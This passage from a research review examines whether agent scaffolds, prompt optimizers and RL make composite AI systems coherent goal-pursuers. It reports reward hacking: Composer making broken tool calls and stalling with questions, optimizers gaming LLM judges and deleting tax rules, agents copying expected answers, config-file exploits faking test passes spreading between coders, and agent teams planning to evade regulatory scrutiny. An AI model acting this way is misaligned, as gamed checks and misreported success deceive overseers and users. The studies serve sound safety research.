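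Using one model for every call also doesn't make the calls a single decision-maker. Each of Moonshot's subagents keeps its own notes and reports only its main conclusions, so the orchestrator acts on less information than the swarm as a whole has. A planner and a reviewer with the same weights can still make different trade-offs when prompted differently. Training seems to be moving control flow and some memory management into the model, while tools, permissions and the division of information between calls remain in the scaffold. The more one model takes over, the more the system's coherence depends on how that model behaves across contexts.

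### RL and the conditions for coherence

RL at Moonshot's scale probably comes closest of the three kinds of optimizer to meeting the five conditions for selection toward coherence, but no single experiment here meets them all. GRPO can train every call on one final score, although many methods add separate rewards for the parts, and Parallel-Agent RL returns to the final score only at the end of training. Shared weights let all the roles change together, but in small steps that may not get past a stretch where every small change does harm. Moonshot's frozen subagents don't change at all. Token budgets and critical steps penalize some kinds of waste, which a plain success rate does not. RL also uses far more rollouts than the other optimizers, 24,000 per benchmark in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, but because of credit diffusion, much of this evidence is used to work out which calls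 mattered. The experiments differ most in the variety of their tasks, from about a hundred tasks on one benchmark at a time in *HarnessX* to hundreds of domains for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

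## What deployed systems show

Most organizations that deploy agents appear to write the scaffold by hand, pay for another company's model, and revise the prompts when something goes wrong, without using any of the three kinds of optimizer. A few coding agents get far more optimization, including one whose developer retrained the model several times a day on its customers' reactions.

### How much optimization ordinary agents get

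Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers how they build and test agents that already have users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilot use. They also ran a 47-question online survey, which drew 306 responses. The main analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

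Developers explained how they produce the prompts for 53 systems. People wrote the prompts entirely by hand for 34% of the systems, and drafted them by hand with a language model's help for another 45%. Only five systems (9%) used a prompt optimizer such as DSPy. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, only one had explored automated optimization. Nie and colleagues cite the 9% as covering any automated design, including simple prompt tuning with a language model's help, but Pan and colleagues count such help in the 45%.

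Training was also rare. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the supplier provided them, five sometimes or always fine-tuned a model on examples, and one used a model trained with RL for scientific discovery. Teams said training takes a lot of work and would have to be repeated whenever the supplier released a new version.

Most of these agents have little opportunity to pursue anything for long. Of 60 systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams built fixed workflows. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. The bug-fixing agent, with its forty calls, would be among the more autonomous systems in this group.

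Some teams keep an old model running because their prompts, scaffold and tests now fit it so closely that a newer model breaks the workflow. People can therefore get stuck at the equivalent of convention X without any optimizer, even if redesigning the workflow around the new model would work better.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their professional networks and events at Berkeley, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. One of them, Agrawal, led the work on GEPA, so their contacts may well use prompt optimizers more than most developers do. But the answers date from 2025, before Meta-Harness and HarnessX appeared, and the use of optimizers may have grown since.

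A count of systems also gives an internal tool with a few hundred users the same weight as a product with a million. And when a team buys a model, the supplier has already trained it, possibly inside the supplier's own scaffold. The survey is good evidence that few teams optimize their own agents, but it can't show how much optimization the average user's agent has received.

### Training a model inside its product

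Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, launched its own model, Composer, in October 2025. Willison noted in *Composer* at the time that the company would not say whether it had started from an existing model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for Composer 2. Cursor trained Composer 2 with RL in the same scaffold its customers use, with equivalent tools.

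During this training, a long rollout can include several stretches of work, linked by summaries the model writes for itself. Every token in the chain, including those in the summaries, gets credit from the final reward. If the bug-fixing agent's executor worked this way, a summary that left out a crucial error message would tend to lead to a failed repair, and training would make such summaries less likely. In Cursor's experiments, training the model to summarize this way produced fewer errors than prompting a model for summaries, and used far fewer tokens. Training on one score thus improves both the work and the notes passed between calls, which is necessary for a team whose members have different information.

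Cursor also charges the model for effort. The penalty depends on $x$, a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ control the curve's shape. Because everything enters one sum, the model faces a fixed exchange rate between, say, a tool call and a thousand tokens of reasoning. But the curve flattens as $x$ grows. With the invented values $k=0.1$ and $q=0.5$, an extra unit of effort costs a third as much after 80 units as it does at the start. An agent that wanted to save computing power would count a unit the same everywhere. Cursor chose the curve because users notice extra effort more on an easy request than on one that already takes hundreds of tool calls. The same behaviour can therefore look wasteful by one set of preferences and consistent by another, so a test of coherence has to specify which preferences it assumes.

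Cursor rewards more than the final result. Its engineers watch the model during training and occasionally add rewards to correct its habits. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

### Live retraining and two exploits

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also trained Composer on its interactions with real customers in early 2026. The company collected billions of tokens from customers using the current version, converted their reactions into rewards and updated the weights. It then ran the new version through its test suites and released it if nothing had become significantly worse. Each cycle took about five hours. The speed mattered because the rewards were noisy, and training works better on data from the current model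 than from an older one.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures suggest a modest improvement, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error, so readers can't tell how certain it is.

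Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to make broken tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, and Composer learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ on average, so a broken call is the better choice. Training could teach this without ever rewarding a broken call, because if it makes the model's other replies to hard tasks less likely, broken calls become a larger share of its replies. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples.

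In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't count against it. Nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. It couldn't count every question as a failure, because some requests are ambiguous.

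Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users object when the agent doesn't help them. That is plausible for cheating that users notice. But the measure of lasting edits will also count an edit as a success if it stays in the code because nobody has read it.

Cursor has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so its account is good evidence that live training can produce such failures. The account doesn't show how common they are, because Cursor chose which cases to publish and could only publish those it had caught.

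The two exploits avoid the same penalty by different means, which looks a little like goal pursuit. But the search for new means probably happened over many weight updates, and Composer simply acquired two habits. A more telling test would be to block one exploit and see whether Composer finds another before any further training, but Jackson and colleagues don't report one.

Later training runs provide a stronger hint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes synthetic tasks in which the model has to rebuild a feature that the company deleted from a working program. In one case, the model found a leftover Python cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. The model adapted its method to the files it found, which a fixed rule such as "look in the Python cache" could not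 do. But these are two selected examples, and many of the other training tasks may have rewarded the same general skill of recovering missing code.

Cursor also used a new method to reduce credit diffusion when training Composer 2.5. A single error, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, hardly affects the final reward of a rollout with hundreds of calls. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint, for that turn only. This solves part of the credit problem, but the engineers decide what counts as an improvement at that turn, so the model no longer learns from the final result alone.

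### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Codex shortens a long history during a task, a process called compaction. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max was the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows in this way. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) adds that the company trained it on real software engineering tasks, such as reviewing code and preparing changes for others to review.

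OpenAI also describes the model as working "coherently" over millions of tokens. Here that means keeping track of a long task, which an agent could do without making consistent trade-offs.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, which covers material up to May 2026, lists the RL recipes behind Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI rewards a summary for its effect on the final result, as Cursor does. Anthropic has documented how a lead agent in Claude Code hands work to subagents, and has described an experiment where sixteen parallel copies of Claude built a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions. These accounts describe how the agents divide up work, but not whether Anthropic trained the model to coordinate with its copies. Moonshot is the only industrial developer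 in the survey that has disclosed training the lead agent, which it does with Parallel-Agent RL.

Benchmarks offer only indirect evidence of how well a model fits its scaffold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports outside tests in which Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when all three ran in Cursor's command-line tool. Composer had been trained in Cursor's scaffold, which probably helped. To separate this advantage from general coding ability, a tester would also have to run Composer in the other companies' scaffolds.

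### Prompt optimization in legal review

*LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) is a rare account of prompt optimizers used in a business. Over several months, Wahi ran them on ten suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine suites involved reviewing contracts and other documents for commercial or compliance problems, and the tenth involved rating code quality. In many suites, the score depended at least partly on a language model judge's verdict.

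In the code-quality suite, the optimizer was supposed to bring the judge's ratings, from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings. In an early version, it replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the placeholder prompt as its best candidate.

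This can happen, for example, when experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5 is off by 1.5 points on average, while a constant score of 3 is off by only 0.5, although it contains no information about any program. Wahi reports that only a human audit caught the problem, but a later table in the paper lists the incident among the automatic system's own rejections.

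Another optimizer found that a judge of written explanations favoured certain standard terms. It changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a passage full of those terms, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision at finding defects did not improve. These percentages probably come from very few cases. The compliance suites, where a judge checks explanations, have at most 19 cases each, and at that size a rate of 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. A rate of 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases, so if both rates come from one suite, they must have different denominators.

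A wrong label can do lasting damage. In one case, a data error marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge counted the report as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Every later review would then have lacked those rules. The optimizer changed the agent's instructions to fit the label, so this could happen without the agent having a goal of its own.

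Some agents did seek out the answers. In early runs with access to files, they listed the working directory, opened saved results from previous tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one suite, but only 68.1% when Wahi removed the files and tools. A badly written case revealed the copying. Its expected answer reported an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

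Wahi's other safeguards affect how the optimizer can search. Fixed checks normally reject any proposal with more than two edits to the instructions or more than one new example, even if a reviewer model has approved it. This makes it harder for the optimizer to memorize the test cases, but also harder to change many things together. The system keeps an edit if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before. Accepting ties could help with the convention problem, because the system would keep an executor prompt that handles both X and Y.

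In about fifty rounds, the automatic safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six were edits the reviewer had approved that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The optimizer did raise performance on the largest suite, by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain, which Wahi sees as real generalization, amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one.

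This is one author's report on private systems built with a single family of models, and most results come from a single run. It shows that these failures happen in practice and explains how, but it can't establish how often other companies should expect them, and Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the list.

### Selection by engineers and customers

Automated optimizers are not the only source of selection. Engineers keep some changes and abandon others, and customers move to products that work better. All three pressures can act on one product, but they change different things and respond to different signals:

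| Pressure | What it changes | Typical signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated optimization of the scaffold | Prompts, sometimes tools and control flow | Pass rate or a judge's verdict | Legal review prompts, about five rounds per run |
| Training of the model inside the scaffold | Model weights | Test results or users' reactions | Composer, about every five hours |
| Selection by engineers and customers | Any part of the product, or the whole of it | Complaints, A/B tests and purchases | Most deployed agents, over successive releases |

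Selection by engineers and customers is by far the most common kind. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Cursor also used human choice as a test. According to AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, users of an early prototype liked its speed but didn't find it capable enough for daily work. The team then aimed for a version that Cursor's own developers would choose every day.

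This kind of selection could make a system more coherent even without an optimizer. Customers judge the finished result, so a system whose planner and reviewer undermine each other will tend to lose business. Engineers can also work out why the parts conflict and switch both the planner and the executor from one convention to another in a single release.

Companies with large products also have enough users to detect small conflicts. In the earlier example, a conflict between planner and reviewer lowers success from 80% to 74%. With 100,000 independent sessions per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so the company would almost certainly detect the drop. With 250 sessions per version, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the company could easily mistake the drop for noise. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 43% serve only hundreds of users.

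However, customers can push a product toward consistency only where they notice a problem. Suppose the reviewer rejects a risky quick repair for one customer and approves an equally risky one for another. Each customer sees only one decision and may find it reasonable. Only the company could discover the inconsistency, by comparing the two sessions, and it has little reason to look if neither customer complains. Customers who pay a flat monthly fee may not care about wasted calls either, but the company will, because it pays for the computing power.

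Engineers can also make an agent reliable more easily by giving it less freedom. The teams in the survey restricted agents to reading data, fixed the order of their actions and required human approval at critical steps. These measures prevent many serious mistakes without making the agent's own choices more consistent. When an unfamiliar case comes up, a person decides what to do, so the agent doesn't need a goal that carries over to that case. So far, selection by engineers and customers seems to favour something close to Drexler's bounded services. It could favour more unified agents if customers started to pay for longer unsupervised work, because nobody would be there to settle conflicts between an agent's parts.

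Commercial success is also an unreliable measure of how coherently an agent pursues goals. Cursor's scaffold has outlasted both its model and the company's independence, which ended when Cursor became part of SpaceX in 2026. Cursor expected the deal to give it access to far more computing power. According to its July announcement, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data for a model built jointly with SpaceXAI included trillions of tokens of interactions between developers and Cursor's agent. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the product had become Grok Build but kept the scaffold that made it popular. Customers evidently valued that scaffold, but a rival with a more consistent agent could still have lost to Cursor on price, speed or access to computing power.

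## Direct measurements of coherence and goal pursuit

Test scores and sales are indirect evidence of whether a composite system pursues a goal. Researchers have also tried to measure goal pursuit directly, though mostly in single models and small simulated worlds. Their measures detect different things, so a system can look purposeful on one and erratic on another.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

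The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It takes a candidate utility function $U$ and compares two predictions of every decision. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other that it tries to maximize $U$ with some level of competence:

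$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $d_t$ is its decision in situation $s_t$, and $n_t$ is the number of options. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ is random when $\beta=0$ and favours options with higher expected utility more strongly as $\beta$ grows.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. With the best value of $\beta$, the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

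Suppose the bug-fixing agent's executor can either run the project's test command or write its own check. The command works only in projects that have tests, but this executor always runs it. If 95% of projects have tests, the hypothesis that the executor wants a working check correctly predicts 95% of its choices, and its MEG is 0.49. If half of the projects have tests, its MEG is zero. If none do, its MEG is the maximum of 0.69, because a system that reliably does the opposite of what a goal requires scores as high as one that reliably does what the goal requires. (MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this.) A high MEG on familiar tasks therefore can't show whether a system is pursuing a goal or following a fixed rule.

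The result also depends on what the utility function is defined over. If it can be defined over the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is a version of Shah's objection to coherence arguments. For the bug-fixing agent, the candidate goal should be about the state of the repaired program, not the text the model writes.

MacDermott and colleagues tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. MEG fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell for optimal policies when they enlarged the target area, because more policies could then reach the target by luck. By the same logic, a high score on an easy benchmark is weaker evidence of a goal than the same score on a hard one. Computing MEG requires running alternative policies in the environment, which may be impractical for a large scaffold.

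MEG tests one candidate goal at a time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) instead tests whether a model's preferences are consistent with each other, which is closer to what the coherence theorems describe. Its test set contains 100 ladders. Each ladder orders versions of one outcome from least to most worth choosing, and the versions differ in the strength of a single property. A faulty ladder could make a consistent model look inconsistent, so human validators checked the ladders and flagged 35 for revision, some because they varied several valued properties at once. A similar test could give the planner and the reviewer the same series of repairs, each breaking more of the program than the last, and ask how much delay each role would accept to avoid the damage. Different answers would show that the roles make different trade-offs.

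### Unused ability and random error

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which says little about what it is pursuing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the model's average performance, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve by using its abilities fully. The difficult part is estimating $R_{\text{full}}$. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first gave the model a separate task, estimating the height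 of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size, which shows how tall the towers would be if the model measured just as carefully when building.

Most of the eight models fell short of full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the measure seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues tested them without scaffolds.

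In a composite system, this measure could show whether a higher score comes from better tools or better goal pursuit. Suppose the planner, working alone, finds the right file for 90% of bugs, and the executor repairs 80% of bugs when given the right file. Together they should repair 72%. If the whole system repairs 54%, and random edits repair nothing, GD is 0.75. Suppose an optimizer then adds a better search tool, and the planner, working alone, now finds the right file for every bug. The expected rate rises to 80%. If the actual rate rises to 60%, the score is 6 points higher but GD is still 0.75. A low GD could also mean that the scaffold loses information between the planner and the executor, so it would not show which part of the system is responsible.

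Repeated runs provide another kind of evidence. If a system fails in the same way every time, it may be pursuing the wrong thing, whereas a system that fails differently each time is probably not pursuing anything consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into these two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

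The sums are taken over tasks. For software repairs on SWE-bench, the researchers ran the agent at least about 30 times on each task and recorded which unit tests each repair passed. They counted repeated failures on the same tests as bias and failures on different tests from run to run as variance.

Across Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence increased with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Task difficulty, which also makes runs longer, doesn't fully explain the increase. When Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same task, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although success rates were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they may have been less consistent. Optimizers that raise scores by making agents take more steps may therefore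 also make them more incoherent.

A scaffold can reduce variance by combining several attempts. Averaging $E$ answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 30 answers reduces variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 9%. A design search could make a system look much more coherent by adding such a step, without changing the goal of any model call.

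Oddly, the measure can also rise as a system becomes more reliable. For a single test that passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is $p$. An optimizer that raises the pass rate from 50% to 90% also raises error-incoherence from 50% to 90%, because the few remaining failures are all unpredictable. An executor that wasted twenty calls repeating the same loop on every run would have no variance. Error-incoherence measures how unpredictable failures are, not whether the system has conflicting preferences.

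### What one call passes to the next

Arike and colleagues introduced a stock-trading simulation in *Technical Report* (2025) to test whether agents keep their assigned goal over long runs. An agent manages a portfolio with one goal, such as profit, while news and messages push it toward another, such as lower emissions. All the agents tended to drift from their goal in runs of more than 100,000 tokens, partly because they increasingly repeated patterns in the earlier text.

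*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Its drift score is 0 when the whole budget is in stocks that serve the goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that work against it. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models and model variants stayed at almost exactly 0.

The researchers then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. In a related test, most models correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. The exact ranking of models is uncertain because each condition had ten runs and results differed greatly between runs.

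Handovers of this kind happen constantly in a composite system. The bug-fixing agent's executor receives a plan and, after the scaffold shortens the executor's history, a memory file from earlier calls. A model that keeps to its goal when it works alone may still continue a mistake from an earlier call.

Exploits can also spread through handovers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first created agents that hack their score. They trained four open-weight models on documents about a coding test environment, then used GRPO on programming problems whose grader had three known flaws. All four models learned to hack. One exploit adds a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes, and another stops the test program early with a success signal.

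Two of these models then became "sources" for clean coders built on 14 different models. The clean coder saw several of the source's passing solutions to other problems before writing its own. Hu and colleagues counted a hack only if the code contained a known exploit, passed the flawed grader and failed a strict one. These are the rates when the coder saw five solutions:

| Clean coder | Source that mainly uses the configuration file | Source that mainly stops the test early |
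|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Stronger models often copied the exploit from much weaker ones. Configuration files probably spread more easily because they look like ordinary test infrastructure. GPT-5.5's rate was low, but in one condition that let it revise failed solutions, it hacked on about 25% of the problems where its first attempt had failed.

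In another experiment, the source left after the first handover, and each clean coder learned from the previous coder's passing solutions. Whether the hack then spreads depends on a propagation factor,

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

where $k$ is the number of solutions the coder sees, $\theta_1$ is the chance that it hacks when exactly one of them contains the exploit, and $u_0$ is its success rate when none do. A rare hack becomes more common if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With $k=5$ and $\theta_1=0.1$, a coder that solves 80% of problems has an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.63, because its genuine solutions crowd out the hacks. On harder problems where it solves only 30%, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.67.

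Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this growth on hard problems. Comments justifying the exploit became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. This is a kind of selection within a team, because the flawed grader determines which solutions the next coder sees. No outer optimizer changes the weights or the scaffold between handovers. The selection favours code that passes the grader and that other coders copy, and a coder can copy an exploit without sharing any aim with the agent that invented it.

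The sources also hacked as planners, a role for which they had no RL training, by recommending exploits in plain language. When one source planned and revised its plans after feedback, coders based on Llama-3.3-70B produced hacks on 40.9% of problems, compared with none when the planner was clean. This is more than a habit of writing one piece of code, but a learned association between coding problems and test configuration files could explain it without a goal. Asking coders to review their own work and using a separate verifier both reduced hacks, though verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

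### Groups and their parts

None of these measures shows whether several agents form a unit. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests this with information theory. One of his criteria compares how well a group-level signal $V$ predicts its own future with how well the states of the individual agents, $X_1$ to $X_n$, predict it:

$$S=I(V;V')-\big[I(X_1;V')+\dots+I(X_n;V')\big]$$

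where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $V'$ is the group signal at a later time. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random, but whether their choices match stays the same from round to round. Neither agent's choice reveals anything about the next round, while the match reveals one full bit, so $S=1$. If ten agents instead all make the same choice and stick to it, each of them predicts the group perfectly, and $S=1-10=-9$. A positive value is therefore evidence that the whole contains information its parts lack, but a negative value doesn't show that the parts work against each other.

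Riedl applied such tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a game in which their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each guess, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others were playing. If they all react to "too low" in the same way, the total overshoots, so they need to take different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with a persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

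Pooled tests found synergy under all three prompts. About 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the criterion above, no more than expected by chance, so the method isn't yet much use for diagnosing a single system. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's future error better than chance only under the third prompt. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that the agents share) predicted success by itself, but the two together did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this to mean that agents need to balance shared direction with complementary roles.

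One added instruction changed how a group coordinates, without any optimizer. Riedl also points out that very simple systems can show synergy. Synergy is evidence of how parts fit together, and a group could have a lot of it even if its members disagreed about what to give up for the result.

Combining agents into a team can also change what a system does with its instructions, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared teams of agents with single agents built on the same model in 12 tasks where a business goal conflicts with ethics. In ten tasks, based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, a consultancy writes a business proposal. In the other two, a software team builds a news recommender, where misinformation attracts more views, and a system for deciding which intensive care patients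 to treat for sepsis, where treatment costs money. To make the comparison fairer, the single agent in the consultancy tasks got a list of the team's roles and was told to simulate their discussion.

A language model graded the proposals on business value and on ethics, using criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The software scores came from running the programs on new data. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, in a task about making consumer lending more profitable, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed loans aimed at low-income areas, with plans to minimize regulatory scrutiny.

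The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1:

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more often, and refusals receive the full ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed refusals from the Opus 4.1 results, 78% of the ethics gap remained (Cohen's $d=1.59$). Human raters also scored 74 proposals and found the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents ($d=0.87$).

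The effect depends strongly on the model. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 except on the news recommender, and no comparable gap appeared with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. The shape of the organization mattered much less across 90 sampled structures.

Combining agents into a team, without optimization, moved these systems toward their assigned business goal, so this result is an important baseline for studies of optimization. Researchers who compared an optimized team with a single agent could easily mistake this shift for an effect of optimization.

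The transcripts also suggest that the team had not acquired a stronger preference for profit. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering whether the whole was ethical. When agents raised concerns, the others did not answer and left them out of later emails, so the final proposal reflected the agents still in the conversation. The ensemble in the AFlow safety experiment filtered out refusals in a similar way.

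### How much small scaffold changes matter

If a behaviour comes from a goal in the model, it should survive modest changes to the scaffold. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, with and without three scaffolds, on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Two scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the models in effect answered a different question. Changing only the question format moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, so part of the apparent loss of safety comes from how it was measured.

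The effect also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the sycophancy test, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better, so a developer couldn't predict the effect on one model from the effect on another.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures behaviour closer to goal pursuit. It plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and records how often agents take them. GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking was 50.9% in its usual scaffold and 58.0% in a shared one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 71.1% in its usual scaffold and 67.0% in the shared one. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 100 matched runs per model, the comparison could have missed a real effect of five or even ten percentage points, but it suggests that these models' tendency to hack doesn't depend mainly on their usual scaffolds.

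Other habits seem to come from the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task varied by a factor of 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models. Two composite systems can therefore have nearly the same score but behave very differently.

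### Telling a goal from a fitted rule

Four kinds of change can show whether a system follows a goal or a rule, illustrated here with the bug-fixing agent:

| Test | Example | A system with the goal | A system with a fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward | Announce that the grader now also rewards short repairs | Writes shorter repairs before any retraining, if it is pursuing the score | Carries on as before |
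| Block the usual route | Remove the test command | Finds another way to check the dates | Keeps calling the command, or skips the check |
| Move to new tasks | Ask it to fix misordered dates in a spreadsheet | Works toward correct dates with different tools | Loses most of what optimization added |
| Remove the cue | Delete the instruction to run tests | Still checks its work | Stops checking |

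Changing the reward is best at detecting systems that pursue the score itself. A system that pursues correct repairs should ignore a grader that starts to reward something else, so it may look just like a system that follows a fixed rule.

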